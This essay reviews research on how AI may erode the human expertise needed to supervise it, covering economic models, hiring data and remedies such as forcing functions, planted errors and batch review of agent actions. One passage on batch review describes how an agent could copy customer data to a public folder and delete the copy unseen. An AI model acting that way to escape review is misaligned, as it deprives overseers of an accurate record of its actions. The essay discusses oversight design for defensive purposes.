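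Weaker human supervision doesn't always lead to more harm. A less skilled supervisor with a good automated check may let through fewer errors than an expert working alone, as long as the check doesn't make too many of the same mistakes as the AI. The argument is most convincing when applied to people who are learning a profession now and will later supervise AI in work that has no exact test of success.

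If the argument is right about programmers and lawyers, the effects could take decades to appear. Those who learned their work before AI could do it will still be checking AI's work in the 2040s. Their employers may conclude that supervision works well with AI. Plant managers in 1983 could conclude the same about automation while people who had once run the plants by hand still oversaw them.

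## Economic models of shrinking expertise

An employer who stops training beginners may be making a sensible choice. A law firm that gives contract review to AI instead of a trainee saves money this year, but if the profession runs short of experienced lawyers in 2045, most of the harm will fall on clients and other firms. Economists call harm to people outside a decision an externality, and several have modelled how this one could leave a society with too few experts.

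### Who pays to train an expert

*The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, starts from Gary Becker's argument that firms won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker once she has them. If a firm spends $100,000 more on a junior than her work brings in, and the training makes her work worth an extra $300,000 over the following years, she and her employers together gain $200,000. But rivals will bid for her, so most of the $300,000 will go to her in higher pay, and the firm that trained her may never recover its $100,000.

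Professions have had juniors do dull work in exchange for training. Garicano writes that a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, so the trainee covers her own cost while she learns. If AI can review the contract for a few dollars, clients will stop paying those rates, and the trainee will have little to offer in exchange for training. Even working for nothing may not be enough, and few trainees can afford to pay their employer. Ide (2025) points out in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that she can't easily borrow the money either, because a lender can't repossess what she has learned.

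A shortage of experts would partly correct itself, because it would raise experts' pay and attract more people to the profession. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, describe a related effect of automation on wages. When automation removes the simpler tasks in an occupation, the remaining work takes more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their wages rise. When it removes the hardest tasks, more people can do the job and wages tend to fall. But higher pay would be slow to correct a shortage, since someone who starts training when the shortage appears may need ten years to become an expert. The prospect of high pay also doesn't help a trainee who can't afford the training now.

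### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to people who check AI's work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) They compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = H / [K × (A + P)]

cost to verify = w × t / S

In the formula for automation, H is how complicated the task is, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a company's private data. In the formula for verification, w is an expert's wage, t is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience.

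Doubling the computing power halves the cost to automate, but there is no similarly simple way to reduce t, the time it takes for a mistake to show. A compiler rejects some kinds of faulty code within milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to become apparent. The formula divides by S, the checker's experience, because an experienced investor can anticipate some of the trouble, but she also charges more. If she has twice the experience of a colleague and two and a half times the wage, her checking costs 25 per cent more than his.

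Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person's wage, minus the share whose results people can afford to check. If AI can cheaply do 70 per cent of tasks and people can afford to check 50 per cent, the gap is 20 percentage points. They expect companies to use AI for tasks in the gap because the companies keep the savings, while other people bear part of the damage from undetected mistakes.

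The gap can be zero even when people can't afford to check any of the work AI does. This would happen if AI could do half of all tasks and people could afford to check only the other half. Catalini and colleagues also calculate a more useful figure, the share of tasks that AI can do and that people can afford to check, which would be zero in this example.

Their forecast that the gap will widen also depends on humans continuing to do the checking. They accept that AI checkers could nominally close the gap, but expect them to make the same mistakes as the AI they check. That concern doesn't apply to Lean, which checks proofs by fixed rules, so the forecast fits contract law much better than mathematical proof.

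### How experience builds up and fades

Cheaper computing widens the gap from one side. On the other side, people may become worse at checking because AI takes over the work that used to give them experience. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop, and describe it with an equation:

dS/dt = δ × Te^γ × (Tm + σ × Tsim)^(1−γ) − d × S

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Experience built up so far |
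| dS/dt | How fast that experience is growing or shrinking |
| Te | Time spent on formal education |
| Tm | Time spent doing measurable work, such as routine coding |
| Tsim | Time spent on practice meant mainly for learning, such as simulated cases |
| σ | How well simulated practice replaces real work, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully) |
| γ | The weight of education relative to practice, between 0 and 1 |
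| d | The rate at which experience fades |
| δ | A scaling factor that converts education and practice into experience |

Education and practice multiply each other, so someone who gets no practice eventually has no experience, however much she studies. In the long run, experience settles at the level where gains equal losses:

S = (δ / d) × Te^γ × (Tm + σ × Tsim)^(1−γ)

Suppose education and practice matter equally in a profession (γ = 0.5), experience fades at a rate of 0.1 a year, and, for simplicity, δ and Te both equal 1. With four units of real practice and no simulation, long-run experience is 10 × √4, or 20. If AI takes over three of the four units, practice falls by three-quarters and long-run experience falls by half, to 10 × √1, or 10.

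Experience falls slowly. The remaining distance to the new level shrinks at a rate of 0.1 a year, so it halves every 6.9 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.1). Experience is still about 19 after one year, about 15 after seven, and a little over 11 after twenty. A manager who checked after a year would find a loss of 5 per cent and might reasonably decide that there was no serious problem.

Simulated practice can make up the loss. If it is half as good as real work (σ = 0.5), six units of it count as three units of real work and bring long-run experience back to 20. However, the profession then spends seven units of time on practice instead of four, and no client pays for the six simulated ones. Catalini and colleagues are fairly hopeful about simulation because AI can also generate realistic practice cases suited to each learner.

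These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has estimated γ or d for lawyers or programmers, and the result is quite sensitive to both. The same cut in practice lowers experience by 24 per cent if γ is 0.8, which might suit a very theoretical subject, and by 67 per cent if γ is 0.2.

The equation also leaves out any learning from checking AI's work, which could matter more than either number. Checking adds nothing to S, although the senior patent lawyers who used AI for three months became better at correcting an application without it. Suppose our professionals use the three units they have saved to check AI's work, and learn half as much from an hour of checking as from an hour of doing the work. They then have the equivalent of 2.5 units of practice, and their long-run experience falls by 21 per cent instead of 50. The Missing Junior Loop is therefore most worrying for beginners,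 who may learn little from checking work they don't yet understand.

#### Experts who train their replacements

Catalini and colleagues describe another threat, the Codifier's Curse, which affects people who already have the experience. Every time an expert corrects an AI's mistake, her employer can record the correction and use it to train the next version. In their equation for the growth of knowledge, each hour that experts spend checking adds β units of knowledge, where β is the share that the company's systems capture. Experts as a group might prefer to keep their knowledge to themselves, but anyone who refuses to sell it will probably lose the money to a competitor.

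This is a good reason for experts to worry about their future earnings, but a weaker reason to worry about expertise itself. A lawyer who has taught an AI to spot a bad clause can still spot one herself, and the equation for experience does not reduce S when a company records what she knows. If the AI has really learned to spot the clause, people also have one less mistake to catch. The harm to oversight would come later, if young people saw that an expert's knowledge soon loses its value and decided not to spend ten years acquiring it.

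### Knowledge as a by-product

Experts also produce knowledge that other people use. A programmer who tracks down a rare fault mainly wants to fix her own program, but she learns something about the software that would help thousands of others, and she may post it on a public forum. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study what happens to this knowledge when AI fixes the fault for her.

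The model separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. People need both to make good decisions, and each makes the other more useful. Someone who puts effort into learning gains context-specific knowledge for herself and adds slightly to her community's general knowledge. She ignores the benefit to the community when deciding how hard to work, because her contribution is tiny. In the basic model, AI gives people context-specific advice and adds nothing to general knowledge.

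General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and financial products appear. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it by its precision, X, which changes from one period to the next as follows:

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + E) + V

E is what everyone's effort adds to the stock of knowledge, X, and V is how much the world changes in the meantime. If V is 0.1 and both X and E start at 5, effort raises the stock to 10 and change in the world then brings it back to 5. If good advice from AI leads people to halve their effort, the stock rises only to 7.5 and then drops to about 4.3. It would eventually settle at about 3.9 if effort stayed at that level.

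But effort probably wouldn't stay there. Learning about a particular patient is less useful to a doctor who understands less medicine. So as general knowledge falls, people have less reason to learn, and it falls further.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The elasticity of effort is roughly the percentage by which people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. If it is below 4, general knowledge settles at a lower level but doesn't vanish. If it is above 4, communities that start with general knowledge above a tipping point can sustain it, while in others it falls towards zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and once accuracy passes a certain level, general knowledge falls towards zero in every community, however much it had at the start.

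#### Why better AI can leave people worse off

People in the model always benefit from better advice if general knowledge stays the same. This benefit is large at first but shrinks, because moving from poor to decent advice prevents many more mistakes than moving from excellent to nearly perfect advice. Meanwhile, each further loss of general knowledge does more damage as less of it remains. With some restrictions on the numbers, Acemoglu and colleagues show that welfare rises with AI's accuracy up to some point and falls after it, even if the elasticity is below 4. That point can be at zero, in which case better AI does harm from the start.

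The decline is so severe partly because the basic model treats context-specific knowledge as worthless without general knowledge. That makes sense for a doctor who has a perfect list of symptoms but no idea what causes them. The assumption is much less reasonable when an AI tells a patient which pill to take, because the right pill will cure her whether or not she understands the disease. Current AI systems supply general and specific knowledge together, so the basic model describes them poorly.

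### How robust is the collapse?

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the result depends on an elasticity nobody has measured. They are right, and 4 is a high threshold. With an elasticity of 4, people would cut their effort by about a third if the reward for learning fell by 10 per cent. Doctors and engineers are unlikely to react so strongly, because they also study to get a licence, avoid being sued and keep the respect of their colleagues. It is more plausible that people who answer strangers' questions online would stop.

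Kallel and El Louadi point to Stack Overflow, a public forum where programmers help one another. Questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. That fits the model, but programmers may still be working through the same problems in private chats or on company websites, sharing less knowledge without necessarily learning less. The fall also isn't enough to estimate the missing elasticity, because it doesn't show how much the reward for learning changed.

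The objection that AI can produce general knowledge is more serious. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins for biologists to use, and the proofs of 2026 are even stronger examples. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension of their model. They find that a steady supply of knowledge from AI keeps general knowledge from falling to zero, but that more accurate advice still lowers the level at which general knowledge settles.

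However, these models assume that AI's advice improves while its supply of new knowledge stays fixed. Real AI systems tend to get better at both together. In the numerical example above, AI that halved people's contribution from 5 to 2.5 but added 3 of its own would leave general knowledge slightly higher than before, at about 5.2. General knowledge could therefore rise or fall, and the effect probably varies by field. It also depends on how soon people can understand and use what AI discovers, which may take years for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

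#### Older experts and their apprentices

In the model, each generation makes its decisions once and is replaced by an identical one. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities include older people who spend much of their time preserving and passing on knowledge. In hunter-gatherer societies, grandmothers who can no longer have children help keep the young alive, and senior doctors and engineers have a similar role. These experts still have reasons to teach when AI gives good advice about today's patient. Even a few of them would keep general knowledge above zero, for the same mathematical reason that a steady supply of general knowledge from AI would.

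Robbins is right about the mathematics, and a fall to zero was never very believable. But the grandmothers had to learn what they know when they were young. If beginners stop learning now, fewer people will be able to fill that role in forty years. Overlapping generations therefore slow the decline and make it less extreme, but they don't prevent it.

In Ide's model, which has overlapping generations, AI can still erode expertise. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts, and each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for. For example, the best lawyer in a city might employ ten novices. If AI takes over part of the routine work, she might need only four, and the other six would find jobs with mediocre lawyers who previously couldn't attract anyone. The city would have as many junior jobs as before and produce more legal work this year. But the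 next generation would have four lawyers trained by the best instead of ten, and they would train fewer excellent lawyers in turn.

Novices would pay the best lawyer to keep them on if they could, but in the model they have no savings and can't borrow. They can offer only their labour, which AI has made less valuable. The result reverses if AI saves the lawyer so much supervision time that she can run several teams at once. With three teams of four, she would train twelve novices, and excellent practice would spread faster than before. Ide thinks the early evidence favours the gloomier outcome, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on whom juniors now work for.

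### When training still pays

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo ask when a senior professional would still want an apprentice, and reach a more hopeful result. As Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains, AI raises the skill a junior needs to be useful, because one who only does what AI can do is worth nothing to the firm. But a well-trained junior can also do more with AI than her predecessors could without it.

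A higher floor, meaning that a novice needs more skill to outperform AI, shortens the apprenticeship. Junior lawyers start on more advanced work and finish their training sooner, so the partners get fewer years of cheap labour out of them. A higher ceiling, meaning that fully trained people produce more, makes up for this if the gain is large enough. Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the first is more than e (about 2.718) times the second, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

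Suppose an hour of AI's legal work is worth $100 and an hour from a fully trained lawyer using AI is worth $300. The ratio is 3, so the apprenticeship is safe. If better AI raises the value of its own hour to $150 but the lawyer's to only $360, the ratio drops to 2.4 and the apprenticeship is no longer guaranteed to survive. If the lawyer's hour rises to $450 instead, the ratio stays at 3, even though AI's work is worth 50% more. The outcome therefore depends on whether the value of skilled people's work keeps pace with AI's, not just on how fast AI improves.

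In this model, the firm's own interest is enough to keep training going as long as expertise adds a lot to what AI can do alone. That condition is hard to meet in some fields. In Goh's trial, physicians using GPT-4 did worse on difficult written cases than GPT-4 alone. These scores don't capture the full value of a doctor's work, which includes examining patients and taking responsibility for them, but a hospital looking only at diagnosis would see little reason to pay for an apprentice. Garicano and Rayo warn that whole careers could collapse if expertise adds too little to what AI can do alone.

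The two hopeful cases, a high ratio in their model and a large time saving in Ide's, both require AI to make experts much more productive, not just replace beginners. Firms may have an incentive to look for such uses, but they have less incentive to care whether a trainee stays in the profession or who she trains later.

### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

The best evidence that young workers are losing jobs in occupations exposed to AI comes from the American payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022, while in the other three-fifths it had grown by about 10 per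 cent. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group (89 against 110, if both start at 100). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier.

Several details fit the models. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment fell among young people in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and grew among experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice.

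Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT's release, and the gap is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

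*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations rose before ChatGPT's launch and did not keep worsening through 2025. If AI were the cause, the risk should have grown as more companies adopted it. Rising interest rates, which tend to discourage hiring, are another possible explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains after they account for each occupation's exposure to higher rates.

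*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses official survey data up to September 2026 and partly supports both sides. It finds a relative decline among young workers in exposed jobs. But it can't establish that reduced hiring was responsible or rule out interest rates as an explanation, and it finds no clear difference between jobs where AI replaces tasks and jobs where it assists.

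*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined whether graduate unemployment rose in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work and AI was already common in offices. It found no significant increase compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed didn't change the result.

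This is good news for graduates. It conflicts less with the payroll data than it seems to, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop is employed without learning to program. The supply of experts depends more on which jobs young people get than on whether they have one. The evidence points to a real decline in their employment in exposed occupations, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause.

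Even a decline that AI caused wouldn't prove a future shortage of experts. If each lawyer can do twice as much with AI, the profession may need fewer lawyers. The payroll data also don't show the changes that matter most in the models. A junior programmer who still has a job may do only a quarter as much coding practice as her predecessors did, or may have moved from an excellent mentor to a poor one, but she would still be counted as one employee.

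### Trainees at the edge of the work

Evidence from hospitals shows more clearly than payroll data what happens to trainees who keep their places. The technology researcher Matt Beane argues in *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* that intelligent technology is disrupting apprenticeship in many professions. His best-known evidence comes from his 2019 study of surgeons who had begun to operate with robots.

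In open surgery, the surgeon needs help, so a trainee holds back tissue, stitches and gradually takes over more of the operation. With a surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console and controls the instruments alone. Beane found that trainees mostly watched, and many qualified with little skill at using the robot. The minority who became good at it had usually found unofficial ways to practise, such as spending long hours on simulators and recordings, or operating with less supervision than the rules intended.

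The trainees lost practice because the surgeon no longer needed their help. The same happens to a junior lawyer when a senior one can review a contract with AI instead. The surgical robots had no AI and made no decisions, so reliance on a machine's judgment can't explain the loss. Nobody had decided to train fewer surgeons, and counting trainees would not have revealed the problem. Beane observed a limited number of hospitals and didn't randomly assign anyone to robotic or open surgery, so his study is better evidence for how the problem arises than for how common it is. It also shows that some learners find substitutes for lost practice, but they broke rules to do so, and hospitals can hardly rely on that.

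Learners can also decide that the training is no longer worth it. Most of the models focus on employers and experts, but a profession can lose its beginners even if no employer turns them away. A student who expects AI to do most of mathematics has less reason to spend years learning to judge whether a formal theorem means what its authors claim.

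## Measures to keep skill and attention

Schools, employers and professional bodies have little influence over what a student expects from AI, but they can make people practise, explain or check work that AI could do for them. Which of these helps depends on whether the person lacks skill or has stopped paying attention. A reminder to pay attention won't teach a trainee to read scans, and practice won't help a radiologist who already reads them well but has stopped looking.

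### Regular work without the machine

The obvious remedy for a fading skill is to keep using it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has recommended this to airlines since 2013, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual flying errors. *Manual Flight Operations*, its alert that year, warned that continuous use of the autopilot doesn't reinforce manual skills. The European regulator, EASA (2013), gave similar advice.

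The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions permit, including the whole departure and arrival from time to time. The captain decides in each case, considering the weather, traffic and crew fatigue. The document advises airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless the airline has scientific evidence for them.

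The warning about quotas is sensible, but it suggests that nobody knew how much practice was enough. The guidance contains no evidence that pilots who follow it keep their skills better than pilots who don't.

The FAA's advice may also encourage practice of the wrong skill. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots had far more trouble navigating without the flight management computer than flying by hand. The FAA lists that study as related reading and notes that manual flying takes more than motor skills, but its examples of practice involve switching off the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the display that tells pilots how to steer. A pilot could turn all of these off and still rely on the computer to track the aircraft's position. A software company copying the airlines would also have to choose which skills its staff practice. An afternoon of tracing faults would probably preserve more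 of what a supervisor needs than an afternoon of typing routine code.

Hospitals could similarly ask endoscopists to do some colonoscopies without detection software. The evidence is mixed on whether this would be enough to maintain their skill. Both the Polish and the Japanese doctors worked with and without the software, but unaided detection fell only among the Polish doctors, perhaps for other reasons.

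If the software works, practising without it on real patients also puts some of them at risk. Suppose it raises the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds an adenoma from 28 to 32 per cent. If she switches it off for 100 of her 1,000 colonoscopies, she will miss adenomas in about four patients whose adenomas she would have found with it on. She could practise on recordings instead, a form of the simulated practice in Catalini and colleagues' model. That would put no patients at risk, but it would train her only to spot polyps, not to steer the camera to where they are hidden.

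### Explaining the AI's code before using it

Beginners have no skill to maintain, so a tool for them has to make sure they practise. The guided tutor in Bastani and colleagues' experiment did this by withholding answers. A tool can also give the answer but require the learner to explain it before using it.

Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, split 78 students and recent graduates of short programming courses into three groups. They knew basic JavaScript but had never worked professionally with React, the toolkit the task required. Everyone had 90 minutes to build a program for choosing university courses. The first group worked without AI. The second could insert code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a click. The third had the same AI, but a window blocked each new piece of code until the learner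 had explained how it worked.

A second AI model, GPT-4o, graded the explanations from 1 to 5 and let the code through at 3 or above. A learner who wrote that clicking a button adds the course to the list would get a 1. She could get a 3 by explaining that the program waits for the database to confirm an enrolment before it updates the screen, so that the two match. If she scored below 3, she received guiding questions from the model and tried again.

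Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and added a bug to everyone's program so that it no longer waited for the database. A course could appear on the screen and then vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug.

| Group (26 people each) | Average building time | Average score for the program | Repaired the fault without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 min | 65% | 18 people (69%) |
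| AI | 48 min | 92% | 6 people (23%) |
| AI with explanations | 65 min | 89% | 16 people (62%) |

Explaining added about 16 minutes, but the people required to do it still finished well before those without AI. By a rough calculation, the true gap in repairs between the two AI groups could be anywhere from 14 to 63 percentage points, and even a 14-point gap would be worth the extra time.

However, the blocking window specifically required learners to explain how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the program keeps, such as which courses a student has chosen. Sankaranarayanan later broke those same updates, so the window had already directed people to the faulty part of the program several times. Of those in this group who repaired it, 64 per cent said the window was the only reason they knew where to look. A fault somewhere else might have produced a much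 smaller gap.

Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself may also have helped, because it gave people more time with the code. The repair task came right after the building task, so the experiment can't show what people would remember a month later.

Sankaranarayanan uses "epistemic debt" for the gap between what people can build with AI and what they can repair alone, and calculates it by subtracting the repair rate from the program's score. The result is hard to interpret because the score is based on the number of checks a program passed, while the repair rate is based on the number of people who managed the repair.

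At first, 72 per cent of the learners in the group called the window annoying or an obstacle, and the group needed an average of 2.4 attempts to get past it. Most of the rejected explanations just restated the request or the code. Outside a monitored session, an impatient learner could paste in an explanation from another chatbot. The experiment didn't include experienced programmers, who might find the window purely a nuisance.

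### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who have the skill but aren't using it need a reason to think when they make a decision. Psychologists call measures that interrupt a decision for this purpose "cognitive forcing functions". Doctors used some of them, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, before anyone applied the idea to AI.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of holding back an AI's suggestion with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

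| How people worked | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| With one of the three forcing measures | 27% | 57% |

Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. It made no real difference to accuracy across all the questions, so people must also have rejected more good advice. By a rough calculation, forcing lowered their accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. The measure is worth using where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice, as it might with a dangerous drug. The three versions didn't differ detectably, so there is no evidence here that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second wait.

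People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though both differences could be due to chance. The people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction could easily choose the one that misleads people most.

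Buçinca and colleagues also reported that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition"). The evidence for this varies by part of the task. When the AI was wrong, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2 to 11 per cent among people with a high need for cognition, and from 3 to 6 per cent among the others, a rise that could be chance. But both groups got much better at picking the ingredient, from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent respectively.

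Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, which gives some support to the concern raised by Buçinca and colleagues.

Most of this research also used questions with a few fixed answers, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out. A radiologist can write down whether she sees a tumour before she looks at the software's answer. This takes about as long as reading the scan without AI, but it guards against overreliance and keeps her in practice. The same approach doesn't work for a 20-page report, because writing one's own version first would defeat the purpose of asking AI for one.

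*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a more practical method for long work. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, others about what would change if one of its steps were different, and others both. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Asking both kinds may have been no better than asking neither. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so user opinion was again a poor guide to what worked.

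### Planted errors

Reviewers lose concentration partly because real errors are rare, so an organisation can plant some for them to find. Airport security software, for example, inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they caught them. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI agent's output in the same way. An employer could give reviewers who miss them a break, other work or more training.

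If a reviewer checks 50 pieces of work a day, planting one error a day would give her something to find daily and take up about 2 per cent of her time.

Unlike approval rates, planted errors also measure a reviewer's attention, because the organisation knows how many there were to find. If a reviewer catches eight of the first ten, her true rate could be anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent, but at one planted error a day that takes 100 working days.

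Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a test of this kind, and it worked well as a measurement. But each tester saw only one such command, so the experiment couldn't establish whether planting them regularly would have kept testers alert. That probably depends on how realistic the planted errors are. If they are cruder than the AI's own mistakes, reviewers will learn to catch crude mistakes rather than the kind the AI makes.

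Planting errors is also riskier in some kinds of work than in others. A fake gun that an airport screener misses is harmless because it exists only on the screen, but if a programmer misses a fault planted in a payment system, someone has to remember to remove it before customers use the system.

### Making an agent's work reviewable

Alert reviewers still can't read 200 actions an hour. Mitchell and colleagues list many changes to software and working arrangements that might help, but theirs is a position paper and they test none of them. The evidence for the main proposals varies a good deal, and little of it comes from work with agents:

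| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Automated checks before human review | Tested with a coding agent: far more effective than human testers in Anthropic's experiment |
| Questions that make the user examine a plan | Tested on AI plans for writing tasks, but not on agents acting in the world |
| Reviewing finished batches of work | Mitchell and colleagues report no test with agents |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation | Mitchell and colleagues report no test with agents |
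| Training people to evaluate AI output | Partly effective against wrong commands in Skitka's flight simulator |

In batch review, an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows the user everything it changed. Suppose the 200 actions form ten batches. The reviewer then has six minutes for each batch instead of 18 seconds for each action, and she can see how the changes fit together. But a list of changes shows only what is different at the end. If the agent copied customers' details to a public folder and later deleted the copy, the list might not show either action. Batch review is therefore safest when the agent lacks permission to do anything irreversible between reviews. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking an agent's summaries against the raw log of its actions, which could catch some of what the list leaves out.

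Rotation can mean moving people to other tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. In support, Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, in which participants noticed more of an automated system's failures after doing its job themselves for ten minutes. The result is encouraging, but watching engine gauges for ten minutes is very different from taking over a half-finished program.

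Employers could also monitor the reviewers. A reviewer who spends steadily less time on each review but approves just as much may have stopped reading. She may instead have become faster, or the agent may have improved. Planting errors to see whether she catches them would help distinguish these explanations. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people change their behaviour to suit what is measured. For example, a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave a page open without reading it.

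### Asking people to explain their work

When finished work no longer shows what someone can do, an examiner has to watch them do the work or talk to them about it. In an essay linked in *Mini-Heap* (Weinberg, 2026), Joe Cruz argues that university courses should be built around debates, oral defences and group discussions, with classes small enough to allow this. A 20-minute oral examination for each of 200 students would take about 67 hours, not including time to discuss the marks.

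Professional researchers now face the same problem. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and publishing there helps people get academic jobs. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. STOC's committee also worried about the number of submissions. The conference received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules.

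STOC's 2027 rules allow everyone, including reviewers, to use AI. But each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name, and the conference publishes all submissions. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the result. The *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides, but an author has to appear on screen and give the talk.

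The public list from STOC shows 1,665 submissions, about double the usual number. The limit evidently didn't stop the growth, though nobody can know how many papers would have arrived without it. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but watching each one once would take a manageable 555 to 833 hours in total, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members.

A video is also a weaker test than a conversation. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), supports the use of videos and expects viewers to notice when an author is reading an AI's script. He may be too optimistic, because authors can rehearse and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step works. A ten-minute call with a reviewer would be harder to fake, but calls for 1,665 papers would take far more organising.

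Fortnow worries that judging papers by the videos will disadvantage non-native English speakers and encourage unconscious bias, and hopes reviewers will concentrate on the paper. STOC's instructions make this worry more serious because they allow reviewers to reject a paper solely for a poor talk. The five-paper limit could also hurt students whose adviser is involved in many projects.

STOC describes the rules as experiments, and authors won't receive its decisions until 1 February 2027. For 2027, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, instead limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. These limits don't test whether anyone understands the papers, and they are hardest on newcomers.

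### The cost of going slower

Most of these measures slow people down now, while any benefit comes later and often goes to someone else. Based on the average times in Sankaranarayanan's experiment, a company that made beginners explain the AI's code would finish three programs in the time a rival that didn't would finish four. The rival's beginners would probably be worse at fixing code without AI, but a customer comparing the finished programs wouldn't see that.

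Users can also avoid the measures, as many Claude Code users do by switching off permission requests. A software maker that removed that option, or added a window like Sankaranarayanan's, could lose customers to a competitor that didn't.

A rule that binds everyone removes the advantage a rival could gain by neglecting skills. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA advises airlines to find opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights, but this advice has no legal force. The EU's AI Act will require competent supervisors for high-risk systems, which should give their employers some reason to pay for practice. STOC's rules come closer to binding everyone, since they cover every paper submitted, and researchers accept them because they want to publish there. But an author who can't explain a paper on video can submit it to a conference that doesn't require this.
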